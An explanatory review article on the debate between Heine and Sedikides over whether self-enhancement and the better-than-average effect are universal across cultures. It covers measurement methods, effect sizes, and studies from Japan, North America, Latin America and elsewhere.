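# Is the better-than-average effect universal? The debate between Heine and Sedikides over culture and self-enhancement

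## What the better-than-average effect is and how it is compared across cultures

The better-than-average effect is the tendency of a group's members to rate themselves, on average, above the group's average member. Psychologists have found it for honesty, intelligence, leadership, driving and many other qualities, mostly among North Americans and Europeans. Since the 1990s, two groups of social psychologists have argued over whether the wish to think well of oneself, which seems to lie behind these ratings, is universal or specific to the West. Steven Heine of the University of British Columbia leads one group, and Constantine Sedikides of the University of Southampton leads the other. Their evidence comes mainly from students, so in this literature "East Asians" usually means Japanese, Chinese or Korean students and "Westerners" means North American ones.

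### How psychologists measure the effect

Many later studies followed the design of *Global Self-Evaluation as Determined by the Desirability and Controllability of Trait Adjectives* (Alicke, 1985). Alicke had two samples of people rate trait adjectives for how desirable each trait was and how much control a person has over it. He used these ratings to pick 154 adjectives covering four levels of desirability and two levels of control. A third sample then rated how well each adjective described themselves and the average college student. The more desirable the trait, the further the self-ratings rose above the ratings of the average student. Students also claimed desirable traits, and distanced themselves from undesirable ones, more strongly when the traits were controllable.

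*Replication and Extension of Alicke (1985) Better-Than-Average Effect* (Ziano, Mok and Feldman, 2020) repeated the 1985 study with 1,573 American online workers and found the same pattern, though the influence of control was much weaker.

Alicke's participants rated themselves and the average student separately. Other researchers ask for the comparison in a single question ("compared with the average student, how honest are you?"), or have people say whether they are above or below average. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019), a review that Sedikides co-wrote, gives two well-known results from above-or-below questions. Of about a million American students taking a college entrance test, 85% put themselves above average at getting along with others, and 94% of surveyed faculty at the University of Nebraska thought they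 were above-average teachers. People can also be asked to estimate their percentile, the share of the group that they equal or surpass. Ola Svenson used this format in 1981 to show that most drivers place themselves above the median for safety and skill, and *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, a close replication with 1,203 participants, had the same result.

### Rating, bias and motive

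The debate often conflates ratings, biases and motives. A rating is the number a person marks on the scale. A bias is a systematic error in a set of ratings relative to some benchmark. The motive at issue here is the wish to see oneself positively, which psychologists can only infer from what people do. Below, "self-enhancement" means the bias of seeing oneself more positively than the chosen benchmark warrants, and "self-enhancement motive" means the wish.

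A researcher who has only self-ratings can tell that a group is biased, but not which of its members are. Take five students whose true levels of some skill are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, for an average of 5. If all five rated themselves correctly, their self-ratings would also average 5. If they instead rated themselves 6, 6, 6, 6 and 7, the average would be 6.2, and the group would have overrated itself by 1.2 points, even though the two best students rated themselves correctly. Identifying the students who were wrong would require knowing their true levels, and there is no agreed test of these for traits like honesty or warmth. This is why Zell and colleagues locate the bias in the group and not in each person who claims to be above average.

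Counting how many people rate themselves above average is riskier than averaging their ratings, because most of a group can be above its mean. If nine drivers in ten have a skill of 8 and the tenth has a skill of 3, the mean is 7.5, and nine in ten really are better than average. Asking about the median avoids this problem, since no more than half of a group can be above its median. Even so, Benoît and Dubra (2011) argue in *Apparent Overconfidence* that most people in a group may rank themselves above the others without reasoning badly, so better-than-average data alone cannot show overconfidence.

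In a hypothetical population, half of all drivers are safe and never crash, the other half have a 40% chance of crashing in any year, and nobody knows at the start which kind of driver they are. After a year, 80% of drivers have had no crash, and their chance of being a safe driver has risen to $0.5/(0.5+0.3) = 62.5\%$. These drivers therefore place themselves in the better half on good evidence, though some of them are wrong. The average belief is still exactly 50%, because 80% of drivers put their chance of being safe at 62.5% and the other 20% put it at zero. The objection therefore has most force against studies that count how many people say "above average", and less against studies that average people's reports of their expected standing.

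It is harder to show that a motive causes the bias, because people can overrate themselves without wanting to. The best-known alternative explanation is egocentrism. When people are asked to compare themselves with the average person, they think mostly about themselves and hardly at all about the average person. Someone who drives well enough concludes that they are above average, forgetting that nearly everyone else drives well enough too. This account predicts that people will rate themselves below average at things that are hard for everybody. In seven samples that Zell and colleagues examined, people rated themselves well above average on easy abilities and clearly below average on hard ones. A simple wish to feel superior would not produce the low ratings on hard abilities.

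Other evidence favours a motive. In an experiment that Zell and colleagues describe, people who had just received bad news about their intelligence showed a larger better-than-average effect than people who had received no news, as if to compensate. But Zell and colleagues also note that people may resist any feedback that contradicts their settled view of themselves, whether or not they want a flattering one. Several causes probably contribute to the same rating, and the mix could differ from one culture to another.

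In *Where Is the Evidence for Pancultural Self-Enhancement?* (2005), Heine distinguishes the motive to self-enhance from the broader wish to be "a good self", meaning a person whom one's own culture regards as appropriate, good and significant. He thinks that this broader wish is universal and that Sedikides would agree, but he denies that people everywhere pursue it by dwelling on their good points more than their bad ones.

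### Effect sizes within and between cultures

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert the results into a common unit, the effect size $d$. It is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their mean. Suppose students in country A rate themselves 5.5 on a seven-point scale of kindness and rate the average student 4.6, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Then

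$$d = \frac{5.5 - 4.6}{1.2} = 0.75.$$

This within-culture effect measures whether students in one culture rate themselves above average. In this debate, a positive value means self-enhancement and a negative value means self-criticism. *In Search of East Asian Self-Enhancement* (Heine and Hamamura, 2007) calls values below 0.4 small and values above 0.7 large.

If students in country B rate themselves 4.9 and the average student 4.6, again with a standard deviation of 1.2, their within-culture effect is $0.3/1.2 = 0.25$. The between-culture effect compares this 0.3-point gap with the 0.9-point gap in country A. If the standard deviation of these gaps is also 1.2, the effect is $(0.9 - 0.3)/1.2 = 0.5$. The within-culture effect shows that students in B enhance themselves, and the between-culture effect shows that they do so less than students in A. But the between-culture effect would also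 be 0.5 if the within-culture effects were 0.25 in A and −0.25 in B, and then students in B would not be enhancing themselves at all.

A small study that Jonathon Brown and Chihiro Kobayashi published in 2002 resembles the first case. By Heine and Hamamura's calculations, the Japanese students rated themselves well above average ($d$ = 0.75), the European American students did so far more ($d$ = 1.94), and the between-culture effect was 0.63. (The between-culture effect does not equal the difference between the other two because the three figures do not all use the same standard deviation.) In this study, the gap between the groups shows that culture matters a great deal, and the 0.75 shows that the Japanese students self-enhance.

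Even a large gap between cultures cannot by itself establish that East Asians lack the motive to self-enhance, since they might have a weaker version of it. Heine's position requires the effect among East Asians to be near zero or negative. Sedikides's position is compatible with the gap, provided that East Asians rate themselves as better than average on the attributes they care about.

Zell and colleagues use a variant of $d$, called $d_z$, which is not directly comparable with $d$. It divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two ratings, rather than by the standard deviation of the ratings themselves. Where a study did not report the correlation between the two ratings, Zell and colleagues assumed it was 0.34. With that correlation, country A's $d$ of 0.75 corresponds to a $d_z$ of about 0.65.

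### Other measures of self-enhancement

A rating against the average peer is only one way of looking for self-enhancement, and the choice of method turns out to matter a lot. Heine and Hamamura list more than a dozen others, of which these come up most:

- For false uniqueness, people estimate what percentage of their peers are better than they are at something, and a group whose estimates average below 50% is claiming too much.
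- For unrealistic optimism, people judge how likely good and bad events are to happen to them, either relative to the average peer or as a percentage that the researcher sets beside their estimate for peers.
- In self–peer comparisons, people rate themselves, others who know them rate them too, and the researcher checks which ratings are higher.
- In studies of success and failure, researchers record whether people persist longer at a task after doing well or after doing badly, which outcomes they remember, and whether they credit their own ability for each.
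- For implicit self-esteem, meaning positive associations with oneself that researchers measure indirectly, people sort words on a computer, and the researcher times whether they pair "self" with pleasant words faster than with unpleasant ones.

Cross-cultural researchers also use self-esteem questionnaires, such as the ten-item scale Morris Rosenberg published in 1965. A lower average in Japan than in the United States would be a between-culture effect, but no score clearly marks the point where self-esteem becomes higher than it should be. Heine and Hamamura therefore compute no within-culture effects for these questionnaires.

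### Independent and interdependent selves

Researchers expected these measures to differ between Japan and America largely because *Culture and the Self* (Markus and Kitayama, 1991) proposed that cultures differ in how people understand the boundary between themselves and others. People with an independent view of the self see themselves as separate individuals who act on stable inner traits and ought to discover and express them. "I am creative" is a typical self-description. People with an interdependent view see themselves primarily in terms of their relationships and roles, so "I am very polite in front of my professor" says more about who they are than a trait they would show in any company. They also have inner traits and opinions, but they see these as tied to situations and consider it mature to control them for the sake of the relationship.

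Markus and Kitayama found the independent view most clearly in America and much of Western Europe, and the interdependent view in Japan and other Asian cultures, Africa, Latin America and parts of southern Europe. They were describing general tendencies rather than every individual, and they suspected that, among Americans, the independent view best describes white middle-class men of Western European descent.

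Culture may affect self-enhancement in two ways, and each side of the debate builds on one of them. The first is that the motive itself may vary. People whose worth lies mainly in inner traits can naturally feel worthy by thinking well of those traits, while people whose worth depends on meeting others' expectations may do better to watch for faults. The second is that the motive may be constant while the traits on which people self-enhance vary. Researchers who take this view therefore sort attributes into individualistic ones, such as "unique", and collectivistic ones, such as "loyal", and look for self-enhancement on each kind separately.

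### The exchange from 1999 to 2007

Heine, Lehman, Markus and Kitayama opened the dispute in 1999 with *Is There a Universal Need for Positive Self-Regard?* Sedikides, Lowell Gaertner and Yoshiyasu Toguchi replied in 2003 with two studies in *Pancultural Self-Enhancement* ("pancultural" means found in all cultures). In 2005 the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* published Heine's criticism of those studies, followed directly by a reply from Sedikides, Gaertner and Jack Vevea. Their reply was a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies.

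Heine and Hamamura published their own, much broader meta-analysis in 2007. That year the two sides also argued again over which studies a fair meta-analysis should include, and Heine, Kitayama and Hamamura replied to Sedikides's side in *Which studies test whether self-enhancement is pancultural?* (2007).

Heine argues that the self-enhancement motive is rooted in North American culture and is weak or absent in Japan, where people more often try to be good people by finding their shortcomings and working on them. Sedikides's thesis of tactical self-enhancement is that people everywhere have the motive and enhance themselves mainly on the attributes that matter to them, and that their culture helps determine which attributes those are.

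## The case that self-enhancement is a Western pattern

In their 1999 paper, Heine and colleagues compared only Japan and North America, because these were the East Asian and Western cultures with the most research on the self. They expected their argument to apply to other cultures only as far as those cultures resembled Japan or North America.

### How everyday practices form the self

The argument starts with how people develop a self. Every community has ideas about what a person is and how to be a good one, and passes them on through child-rearing, schooling, proverbs and manners. Heine and colleagues call these ideas and practices "selfways". Through repetition, children form habits of thinking that fit the practices around them, while other ways of thinking remain undeveloped. As adults, they continue these practices. If two communities have different enough practices, their members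 should judge themselves differently.

North American children learn that they are separate and special. Babies get their own beds and rooms, preschools make each child a star for a day or a week, and adults praise freely. The ideal adult is competent and self-sufficient, and people mainly judge for themselves whether they have reached that ideal, so an inflated self-opinion can go unchallenged for years. The paper cites a survey in which a quarter of American high-school students placed themselves in the top 1% for getting along with others. Feeling inadequate is especially painful in this setting because it suggests that one is failing to meet the cultural ideal.

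Japanese children learn *hansei*, the practice of looking back over an event to find what they did badly and how to do it better. Parents and teachers also teach a shared ideal of the good child or good student, and comparing oneself with an ideal can only reveal faults. These faults are not so alarming, because Japanese people are more likely than North Americans to attribute achievement to effort, and anyone can try harder. In one national survey, "effort" was the most liked word in Japan, closely followed by "perseverance". Chris Arnold, an American who played baseball in Osaka, said that Americans, unlike the Japanese, expect practice to stop helping at some point.

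The last step in the argument concerns face, a person's standing in the eyes of others. Only other people can grant face, so privately overrating one's abilities can raise self-esteem but does nothing to earn face. Finding one's faults and visibly working on them shows commitment to the group and wins its approval. Heine and colleagues call this pattern self-improvement, and they think it serves much the same purpose for Japanese people as self-enhancement does for North Americans.

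Much of this account relies on ethnographies, sayings and anecdotes, and one could also find American sayings that praise modesty and hard work. The account gives a reason why Japanese people might be self-critical, but researchers need measurements to show that they are.

### Self-esteem scores and moving abroad

Heine and Darrin Lehman gathered scores on Rosenberg's self-esteem questionnaire from more than 4,000 students in Canada and Japan. Fewer than 7% of the European Canadians scored below the middle of the scale. Scores among Japanese students who had never lived abroad were moderate and spread roughly evenly around their average. Among people of Asian descent, scores rose with exposure to North American life, and third-generation Asian Canadians scored the same as European Canadians.

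Heine and Lehman also followed people who moved between Japan and Canada. Japanese exchange students gained 1.8 points on the questionnaire during their first seven months in Canada, and Canadians who went to teach English in Japan lost 1.0 point over a similar period. But when the researchers tested a second group of Japanese students before they left home, the gain after seven months in Canada was only 0.3 points and not statistically significant. The first group had taken its first test a few days after landing, so some of its gain may have been recovery from the strain of arriving. Movers may also learn how people around them talk about themselves without coming to feel any different.

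Another result is more directly relevant to the dispute with Sedikides. If self-esteem came from living up to whatever one's culture values, Japanese students who saw themselves as more interdependent should have had higher self-esteem. Instead, self-esteem in Japan, as in Canada, rose with independence and had almost no relation to interdependence. This counts against a universal self-esteem motive only if the questionnaire can detect a Japanese form of self-esteem, and Heine and colleagues leave open the possibility that it cannot.

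### Experiments on self-criticism

In 1991 Markus and Kitayama asked American and Japanese students what share of their peers surpassed them on various traits and abilities. According to Heine, the Americans rated themselves far too highly on both independent and interdependent traits, while the Japanese showed very little bias on either. *Self-Enhancement in Latin America* (Salvador et al., 2025) instead reports that the Japanese showed a reduced bias for abilities, none for independent traits, and self-criticism for interdependent ones. In both accounts, the Americans self-enhanced much more. The accounts conflict over whether the Japanese rated themselves more favourably or less favourably on interdependent traits, so the study is weak evidence about Sedikides's expectation that Japanese people self-enhance on those traits.

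In a 1997 study, Kitayama, Markus and two colleagues asked American and Japanese undergraduates to describe situations in which their self-esteem had gone up or down. They then gave a random sample of situations from each country to new groups of students in both countries, who judged whether each situation would affect their own self-esteem, in which direction and by how much. The Japanese students found failures more relevant to their self-esteem than successes, and expected failures to lower it more than successes would raise it. The Americans showed the opposite pattern.

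Because both groups judged the same mixture of American and Japanese situations, the researchers could separate the effect of the person from the effect of the situation. Both groups rated the American situations as better for self-esteem than the Japanese ones. Someone who grows up in Japan therefore seems both to react more strongly to failure and to encounter more situations that feel like failure. The design's weakness is that students were predicting their feelings about imagined events, and they may have predicted what they thought they ought to feel.

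Two later experiments avoid this problem by recording behaviour. In a study published in 2000, Heine, Toshitake Takata and Lehman gave Canadian and Japanese students an intelligence test, then asked them to work out whether they had done better or worse than the average student at their university, to see how much evidence they needed before deciding. Canadians were reluctant to conclude that they had done worse, whereas Japanese students accepted that conclusion more readily than the conclusion that they had done better.

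In the other experiment, published in 2001, Heine and six co-authors gave Canadian and Japanese students a bogus creativity test and invented results saying they had succeeded or failed. The experimenter then left on a pretext, and a hidden camera recorded how long each student kept working on a related task. Canadians worked significantly longer if they believed they had succeeded on the first task, while Japanese students worked significantly longer if they believed they had failed.

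Politeness does not easily explain these two results. A polite person adjusts what they tell an audience, but the students in the persistence experiment thought they were alone. Politeness could have influenced the verdict students gave in the intelligence-test experiment, but they had no reason to think anyone was interested in how much evidence they needed to reach it. A lifetime of modest behaviour might still shape what people do in private, but this is close to Heine and colleagues' own view that cultural practices become psychological habits.

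The motive behind this persistence is less certain. Heine thinks Japanese students accept a failure and want to correct it. But a student might also work longer because they dislike thinking of themselves as bad at something, which would mean they want a positive view of themselves and are trying to earn it. Heine reports that the researchers also asked how important the task was for succeeding in life. Westerners rated it as more important after success, while Japanese students rated it as more important after failure. This favours Heine's interpretation, because people protecting a good opinion of themselves would more naturally decide that the task they had failed did not matter.

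In 1997, Heine and Lehman tested for self-protection by having Canadian and Japanese students rate some compact discs, choose between two that they liked, and rate them again. North Americans usually raise their rating of the disc they chose and lower their rating of the one they gave up. Psychologists interpret this as people reassuring themselves that they chose well. The Canadians showed this pattern, more strongly after unflattering feedback about their personalities and hardly at all after flattering feedback. The Japanese students did not show it in any condition, even though the feedback concerned interdependent traits that should have mattered to them.

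### Explanations that the 1999 paper rejected

Heine and colleagues considered whether Japanese people enhance their groups instead of themselves, and the available studies suggested that they do not. Kitayama and colleagues asked residents of two earthquake-prone cities in the United States and two in Japan about the danger. Americans thought the other city was slightly more vulnerable than their own, while Japanese residents thought their own city was more at risk. Canadians were also more positively biased than Japanese people about their families and universities.

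Researchers might also have asked about the wrong traits. Japanese students rated perseverance and getting along with others as especially important, but they tended to say that they needed to do better even on these, and they saw themselves as further from their ideals than North Americans did. This answer is incomplete, because someone can feel that they fall short of their ideal of perseverance and still believe that they persevere more than most people.

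The paper also considered whether Japanese participants were hiding high opinions of themselves out of modesty, and argued against this mainly by citing the behavioural evidence above.

Heine and colleagues report one clear exception to the Japanese pattern. Japanese and North American students both described their own relationships as closer, more supportive and more understanding than those of their peers, and to a similar degree. Heine and colleagues think the Japanese bias comes mainly from admiration for the other person, and they note that people's opinions of their relationships are unrelated to their self-esteem. But an interdependent person should care most about relationships, so this is also the kind of positive bias one would expect from Sedikides's thesis.

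### Being a good person without self-enhancement

Heine argued in 2005 that people everywhere want to be a good person by the standards of their culture, and that self-enhancement is only one means to that end. A psychologist who has studied only North Americans can easily mistake self-enhancement for the universal wish, because in North America the two usually go together.

Heine draws a comparison with religious belief. People in nearly all cultures believe in an afterlife, but belief in reincarnation is much less widespread. A theory of how humans evolved to believe in an afterlife therefore explains something universal, but a similar theory about reincarnation would treat a belief as universal when it is not. Heine thinks evolutionary theories of self-enhancement make the same mistake. If the motive evolved to help people gain status and belonging, as Sedikides and his co-authors had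 suggested, it should be strongest where people care most about these things. East Asians arguably care about them more than Westerners do, yet they enhance themselves less.

The comparison works only if self-enhancement is missing in some cultures, as belief in reincarnation is. If Japanese people have a weaker or more selective form of the motive, an evolutionary theory could still explain the motive, with culture determining its strength. Heine's universal wish is also hard to test. He admits that a common measure for the different ways of being a good person would be difficult to find, and without one, almost any conduct that a culture approves of could count as evidence for the wish.

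### Latin America

The 1999 explanation relies heavily on interdependence, so it can be tested in other interdependent cultures. Researchers usually describe Latin Americans as interdependent, and Salvador et al. looked for self-enhancement among them in three studies with a total of 1,246 participants. Kitayama co-authored both this paper and the 1999 one.

The first study compared 201 Mexican and 201 European American adults. On a seven-point scale of positive traits, Mexicans rated themselves 0.40 points above the average member of their community, and European Americans rated themselves 0.67 points above. Participants also estimated what percentage of their community surpassed them, so that an average below 50% indicates self-enhancement:

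| Kind of trait | Mexicans | European Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | 45% | 47% |
| Independent traits | 49% | 51% |
| Interdependent traits | 44% | 40% |

Both groups enhanced themselves on abilities and interdependent traits, and neither did so significantly on independent traits. The two groups did not differ significantly. Each kind of trait had only two or three items, and agreement among some of them was low, so the differences between kinds of trait are less reliable than the overall bias.

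In the second study, students drew their social networks, using circles for themselves and their friends. The 171 Colombians and 198 European Americans drew themselves clearly larger than their friends, by similar amounts, but the 178 Japanese students did not.

The third study tested whether interdependence could encourage self-enhancement. Before drawing their networks, 151 Ecuadorian and 137 European American students wrote about either their similarities to family and friends, to bring interdependence to mind, or their differences from them, to bring independence to mind. The Ecuadorians drew their own circle 8.5 mm wider than their friends' circles after writing about similarities, and 4.3 mm wider after writing about differences. The topic made no difference to how the Americans drew their circles. Earlier researchers had also found the Ecuadorian pattern among Moroccans.

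Salvador et al. suggest that Latin Americans maintain relationships by being warm and positive towards one another, and that some of this positivity extends to the self. In Japan, people maintain relationships partly through modesty, so self-enhancement would make this harder. The circle-drawing results agree with the 1999 description of Japan, but the Latin American results considerably narrow the 1999 explanation, since interdependence in general does not suppress self-enhancement. Defenders of the 1999 account can still hold that local practices determine how people become good members of their culture, but to make predictions they now have to specify in advance which kinds of interdependence discourage self-enhancement.

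The evidence that Latin Americans self-enhance is stronger than the evidence that this tendency has interdependent roots, which comes from one experiment. In that experiment, a large circle might mean that people feel central to their network, not that they think they are better than their friends. Earlier research had also found that Americans self-enhance more after thinking about independence, but they did not do so in this experiment.

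The Mexican results don't clearly favour Sedikides either. Latin Americans prize *simpatía*, a warm and agreeable way of dealing with others, so if his thesis is right, they should self-enhance especially strongly on traits such as "friendly" and "pleasant". But Mexicans rated themselves only 0.12 points above average on these traits, compared with 0.59 points on the others. The researchers had chosen the traits for another purpose and sorted them this way only afterwards, so this was not a planned test.

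### Income inequality

Japan and the United States also differ in how evenly they distribute income. Loughnan, Kuppens and colleagues (2011), in *Economic inequality is linked to biased self-perception*, asked whether income inequality might explain self-enhancement better than individualism does. They surveyed 1,625 people in 15 countries, nearly all of them university students. Participants rated how much of each trait they had compared with the average student, and how desirable the trait was. Loughnan and colleagues measured self-enhancement by how steeply the self-ratings rose with desirability, much as in Alicke's original study.

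Self-ratings rose with desirability in every country, and the slope was statistically significant in each, but it varied widely. Self-ratings rose by 0.40 points per point of desirability in Venezuela and only 0.07 in Japan. Both countries rank as highly collectivist, but incomes are far more equal in Japan. Across the 15 countries, self-enhancement correlated at 0.79 with the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one person has all of it. Adding a country's individualism score to its Gini coefficient did not improve the researchers' predictions of self-enhancement.

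Loughnan and colleagues suspect that inequality makes people more competitive, and that competition encourages them to see themselves as superior. They did not measure competitiveness, but they cite a 2003 study in which Takata had Japanese participants compete for a prize that only the winner would get. These participants self-enhanced about as much as Americans do. This is a problem for the 1999 account because it suggests that Japanese people can readily self-enhance when the situation rewards it.

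The survey weakens the case that individualism is the main cause, but it does not establish that inequality is. It covered only fifteen countries, and a correlation between countries cannot show causation. As Loughnan and colleagues point out, students in unequal societies may really stand further above the rest of the population, which could affect their ratings even when researchers ask about the average student. The individualism scores came from older research on whole countries, so the survey did not test whether participants' own independent or interdependent views of themselves affected their ratings.

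Some psychologists doubt that the Japanese are collectivist and Americans individualist. Matsumoto (2018), in *Time to rethink the common view*, endorses a review by Yohtaro Takano and Eiko Osaka, who conclude that the data do not support this usual picture. If they are right, the 1999 paper may describe Japanese self-criticism correctly but be wrong about its cause.

Loughnan and colleagues' results also suggest that Japan may not represent East Asia well. On the 20 traits that each country's participants considered most desirable, Japanese students rated themselves 4.12 on average, where 4 means having as much of a trait as the average student. Japan was the only one of the 15 countries whose average was not significantly above 4. The Chinese, South Korean and Singaporean students all rated themselves as better than average.

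## The case that people everywhere enhance what their culture values

Sedikides and his colleagues accept that East Asians often rate themselves more modestly than Westerners do, but they deny that this shows a weaker motive to self-enhance. They argue that culture affects which qualities people care about and how openly they can claim them.

### One motive, expressed selectively

Sedikides and Michael Strube set out the theory in 1997 as the Self-Concept Enhancing Tactician model. *On Pancultural Self-Enhancement* (Gaertner, Sedikides and Chang, 2008) explains that people who constantly praise themselves invite ridicule and damage their reputations, so it is safer to claim superiority only on the qualities they care about most, and to hold back or even belittle themselves on the rest. Because cultures teach their members what a good person is like, people in the same culture tend to care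 about similar qualities. If the theory is right, Americans will mainly claim to be more independent or original than their peers, and Japanese people will mainly claim to be more loyal or cooperative.

In *On the Panculturality of Self-enhancement and Self-protection Motivation*, Sedikides, Gaertner and Cai (2015) compare the self-enhancement motive to hunger. People get hungry everywhere, even though cuisines differ and some cultures encourage people to eat less. Someone who criticises themselves may still want to think well of themselves, just as someone who eats little may still be hungry.

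The comparison also shows why the theory is hard to test. Researchers can estimate hunger without watching people eat, such as by asking when they last had a meal, but they have to infer the self-enhancement motive from behaviour. If both self-praise and self-criticism can express the motive, neither can be evidence against it. The theory is testable only if its supporters say in advance where people will self-enhance.

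They do predict that Japanese people self-enhance more on collectivistic attributes than on individualistic ones, but even this prediction is less firm than it looks. Gaertner, Sedikides and Chang suggest that other people may be especially quick to notice boasts about qualities that the culture prizes. If so, people might self-enhance most on qualities that they value personally but their culture does not. That would still be tactical, but it would undermine the prediction.

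### The two studies of 2003

Sedikides, Gaertner and Toguchi began with a pilot test. Students read descriptions of independent and interdependent selves, based on Markus and Kitayama's work, and judged which behaviours and traits fitted each. The individualistic traits included "self-reliant", "unique", "free" and "separate". The collectivistic ones included "cooperative", "loyal", "patient" and "self-sacrificing".

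In the first study, American and Japanese students imagined belonging to a 16-person business group and rated how well various attributes described them compared with a typical member. The Americans rated themselves above the typical member on individualistic attributes but not on collectivistic ones, and the Japanese students did the reverse. Overall, the two groups self-enhanced to a similar degree.

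The second study used only American students, whom the researchers classified by questionnaire as having a more independent or more interdependent view of themselves. The independent students self-enhanced more on individualistic attributes, and the interdependent students did so more on collectivistic ones. Each group also considered its own kind of attribute more important, and a statistical analysis suggested that this difference in importance helped explain the difference in self-enhancement. The analysis cannot establish whether people claim the qualities they value or come to value the qualities they think they have.

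### Heine's objections and the replies

Heine argued in 2005 that neither study was a serious test of universality. The Japanese students in the first study were living in the United States and answered in English, and earlier research had linked both conditions to greater self-enhancement among East Asians. The second study had no East Asian participants. Heine compared the studies with the research of the psychologist Paul Ekman, who went to the interior of New Guinea to find out whether facial expressions are universal. He wrote that Ekman's case would have been much weaker if Ekman had studied international students in San Francisco.

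This objection may explain why the Japanese students self-enhanced as much as the Americans, but not why they favoured collectivistic attributes, since living in America should, if anything, have pushed them towards individualistic ones.

Heine's other main objection is more damaging. Claiming more of a quality than others have is flattering only if the quality is desirable, and Sedikides and his co-authors had not shown that all of theirs were. One of the individualistic behaviours was to "engage in open conflict with your group", and another was to scream at the group when it was making the wrong decision. A student who claimed to do these things more than others would have counted as a self-enhancer. Heine concluded that the first study showed only that Americans describe themselves as individualistic and Japanese students as collectivistic. He found the second study close to circular,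 because it showed that people who called themselves independent on one questionnaire also did so on another.

The importance ratings in the second study are a partial answer, because people are unlikely to rate a quality as important to them if they think it is bad. But these ratings came from Americans, so they cannot show that Japanese students valued the collectivistic attributes.

Gaertner and colleagues answered more of the criticism in their Taiwanese study. They tested 60 undergraduates from three universities, in Chinese, on 14 traits. Eleven traits came from the 2003 list, and the researchers added "compliant", "tolerant" and "modest" after consulting Taiwanese people. Students compared themselves with the average student of their age and sex on a six-point scale, where an average of 3.5 would mean no bias. They averaged 4.29 on collectivistic traits and 3.99 on individualistic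 ones, a difference of $d$ = 0.39. They also rated the collectivistic traits as more important (4.77 versus 4.48 out of 6).

These students lived in their own country and answered in their own language, and they still self-enhanced more on collectivistic traits. But they also placed themselves clearly above average on individualistic traits, which the Japanese students of 2003 had not done. The scale may have contributed, since it had no neutral option and students who felt average had to choose between "slightly more" and "slightly less". The high importance ratings make it less likely that students disliked the traits, although an average over seven traits could hide one or two they disliked.

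The study had no Western sample. Gaertner and colleagues reply that they did not need one, because they read Heine's side as claiming that Westerners self-enhance and East Asians do not. Any reliable self-enhancement in Taiwan would refute that claim, even if Americans self-enhanced more. This answers the absolute claim well, but it does not address the weaker view that East Asians are less motivated to self-enhance.

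The American half of the 2003 pattern has also been hard to reproduce. In the survey by Salvador et al., European Americans self-enhanced on interdependent traits but not significantly on independent ones, the opposite of what Sedikides's side found. In two studies Jenny Kurman published in 2001, Singaporeans self-enhanced more on communal traits, which concern relations with others, than on traits of personal agency, as the tactical model predicts, but Israeli Jews showed no clear difference. Heine doubted that the lack of a pilot test in some earlier studies could explain such conflicts. He pointed out that Markus and Kitayama had classified the traits themselves, and that they presumably understood their theory at least as well as students who had just read a description of it.

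### Personal importance

In a 2002 study, Brown and Kobayashi avoided the problem of sorting traits by asking each person which ones mattered to them. The Japanese students rated themselves above average overall, and more so on the traits they considered more important. Heine and Hamamura later found the same pattern. Ito had reported in 1999 that Japanese participants rated themselves above average on more important traits and below average on less important ones.

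These results support Sedikides's view better than the 2003 studies do, because the participants were not Japanese students abroad and the researchers did not have to decide for them what was collectivistic.

But Heine points out that the link between self-enhancement and a trait's importance appears only when people compare themselves with an average person. He thinks such comparisons inflate ratings of any individual, not just oneself. In a 2002 study, he and Kristen Renshaw instead compared people's self-ratings with ratings by their peers. Japanese participants were more self-critical on important and desirable traits than on other traits, while Americans self-enhanced more on desirable ones. Peers may be generous on the traits everyone values, which would make the Japanese self-ratings look harsher than they were. But that could not explain why Japanese students in the 2001 persistence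 experiment considered a task more important after failing at it.

### Modesty and payment for accuracy

Japanese and Chinese people may also think better of themselves than they are willing to say. Modesty has long been a social norm in East Asia, and *Prototype of Chinese Modesty* includes a Confucian proverb that arrogance brings loss and modesty brings gain. If people follow this norm on questionnaires, researchers will underestimate their self-enhancement.

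The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi argued that Japanese people present themselves modestly by default, even on anonymous questionnaires, unless they have a reason to be accurate. In *An Experimental Study of Self-Effacement and Self-Enhancement among the Japanese*, Suzuki and Yamagishi (2004) gave 110 participants a 20-question test of "cognitive ability" and asked them to judge whether they had scored above or below their school's average. To give some participants a reason to be accurate, they offered them a bonus for a correct judgement, while the others received a fixed reward.

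Yamagishi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2012), in *Modesty in self-presentation*, compared self-judgements in Japan and the United States with and without payment for accuracy. When participants had no particular reason for judging themselves, Japanese participants tended to underrate themselves and Americans, especially men, tended to overrate themselves. When paid for accuracy, Japanese participants also overrated themselves, and the difference between the countries disappeared.

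This is strong evidence that Japanese people's unpaid answers can understate their real opinions of themselves. It also complicates Heine's suggestion that modest practices become psychological habits. If a small payment changes the answer, the habit may affect what people say without lowering their opinion of themselves. But participants judged only one kind of ability, and egocentrism could also produce above-average answers. A default way of answering questions also doesn't explain why Japanese students in the 2001 experiment worked longer after failure.

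Duttle and Shichijo (2015), in *Default or Reactance?*, looked for the same effect among 100 German and 50 Japanese students. The students solved ten visual puzzles and then guessed which fifth of their group they were in, earning four euros or the equivalent in yen for a correct guess. Duttle and Shichijo concluded that payment reduced the cultural difference in how highly students ranked themselves. In their main experiment, however, the unpaid comparison was about other skills, such as mathematics, so the type of question could account for some of the difference between the paid and unpaid results.

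### Betting on oneself

In *Seeing the self through rose-colored glasses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022) used bets instead of ratings. They recruited 107 European Canadian, 122 Asian Canadian and 109 Korean students and gave them ten tasks, such as solving riddles and spotting differences between pictures. Students saw or tried part of each task, then decided whether to bet on succeeding. Those who bet won a dollar if they succeeded and lost one if they failed. For those who declined, a coin toss decided whether they won or lost the dollar, so betting made sense only if students thought they were more likely to succeed than fail.

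Every student attempted every task, so the researchers could count two kinds of mistake. They measured positive illusions as the share of a student's bets that failed, and negative illusions as the share of declined bets that would have succeeded. For example, a student who bet on six tasks and failed two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33, for positive illusions. If the student succeeded at one of the four remaining tasks, they would score 1/4, or 0.25, for negative illusions.

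The three groups did not differ significantly on either measure. The Koreans succeeded more often overall, but the result was the same when the researchers removed the five tasks on which success rates differed between groups. A second study compared 74 European Canadians with 66 Asian Canadians on eight tasks, this time without a preview, and again found no difference. Students' illusions were also unrelated to how desirable they considered success on the tasks.

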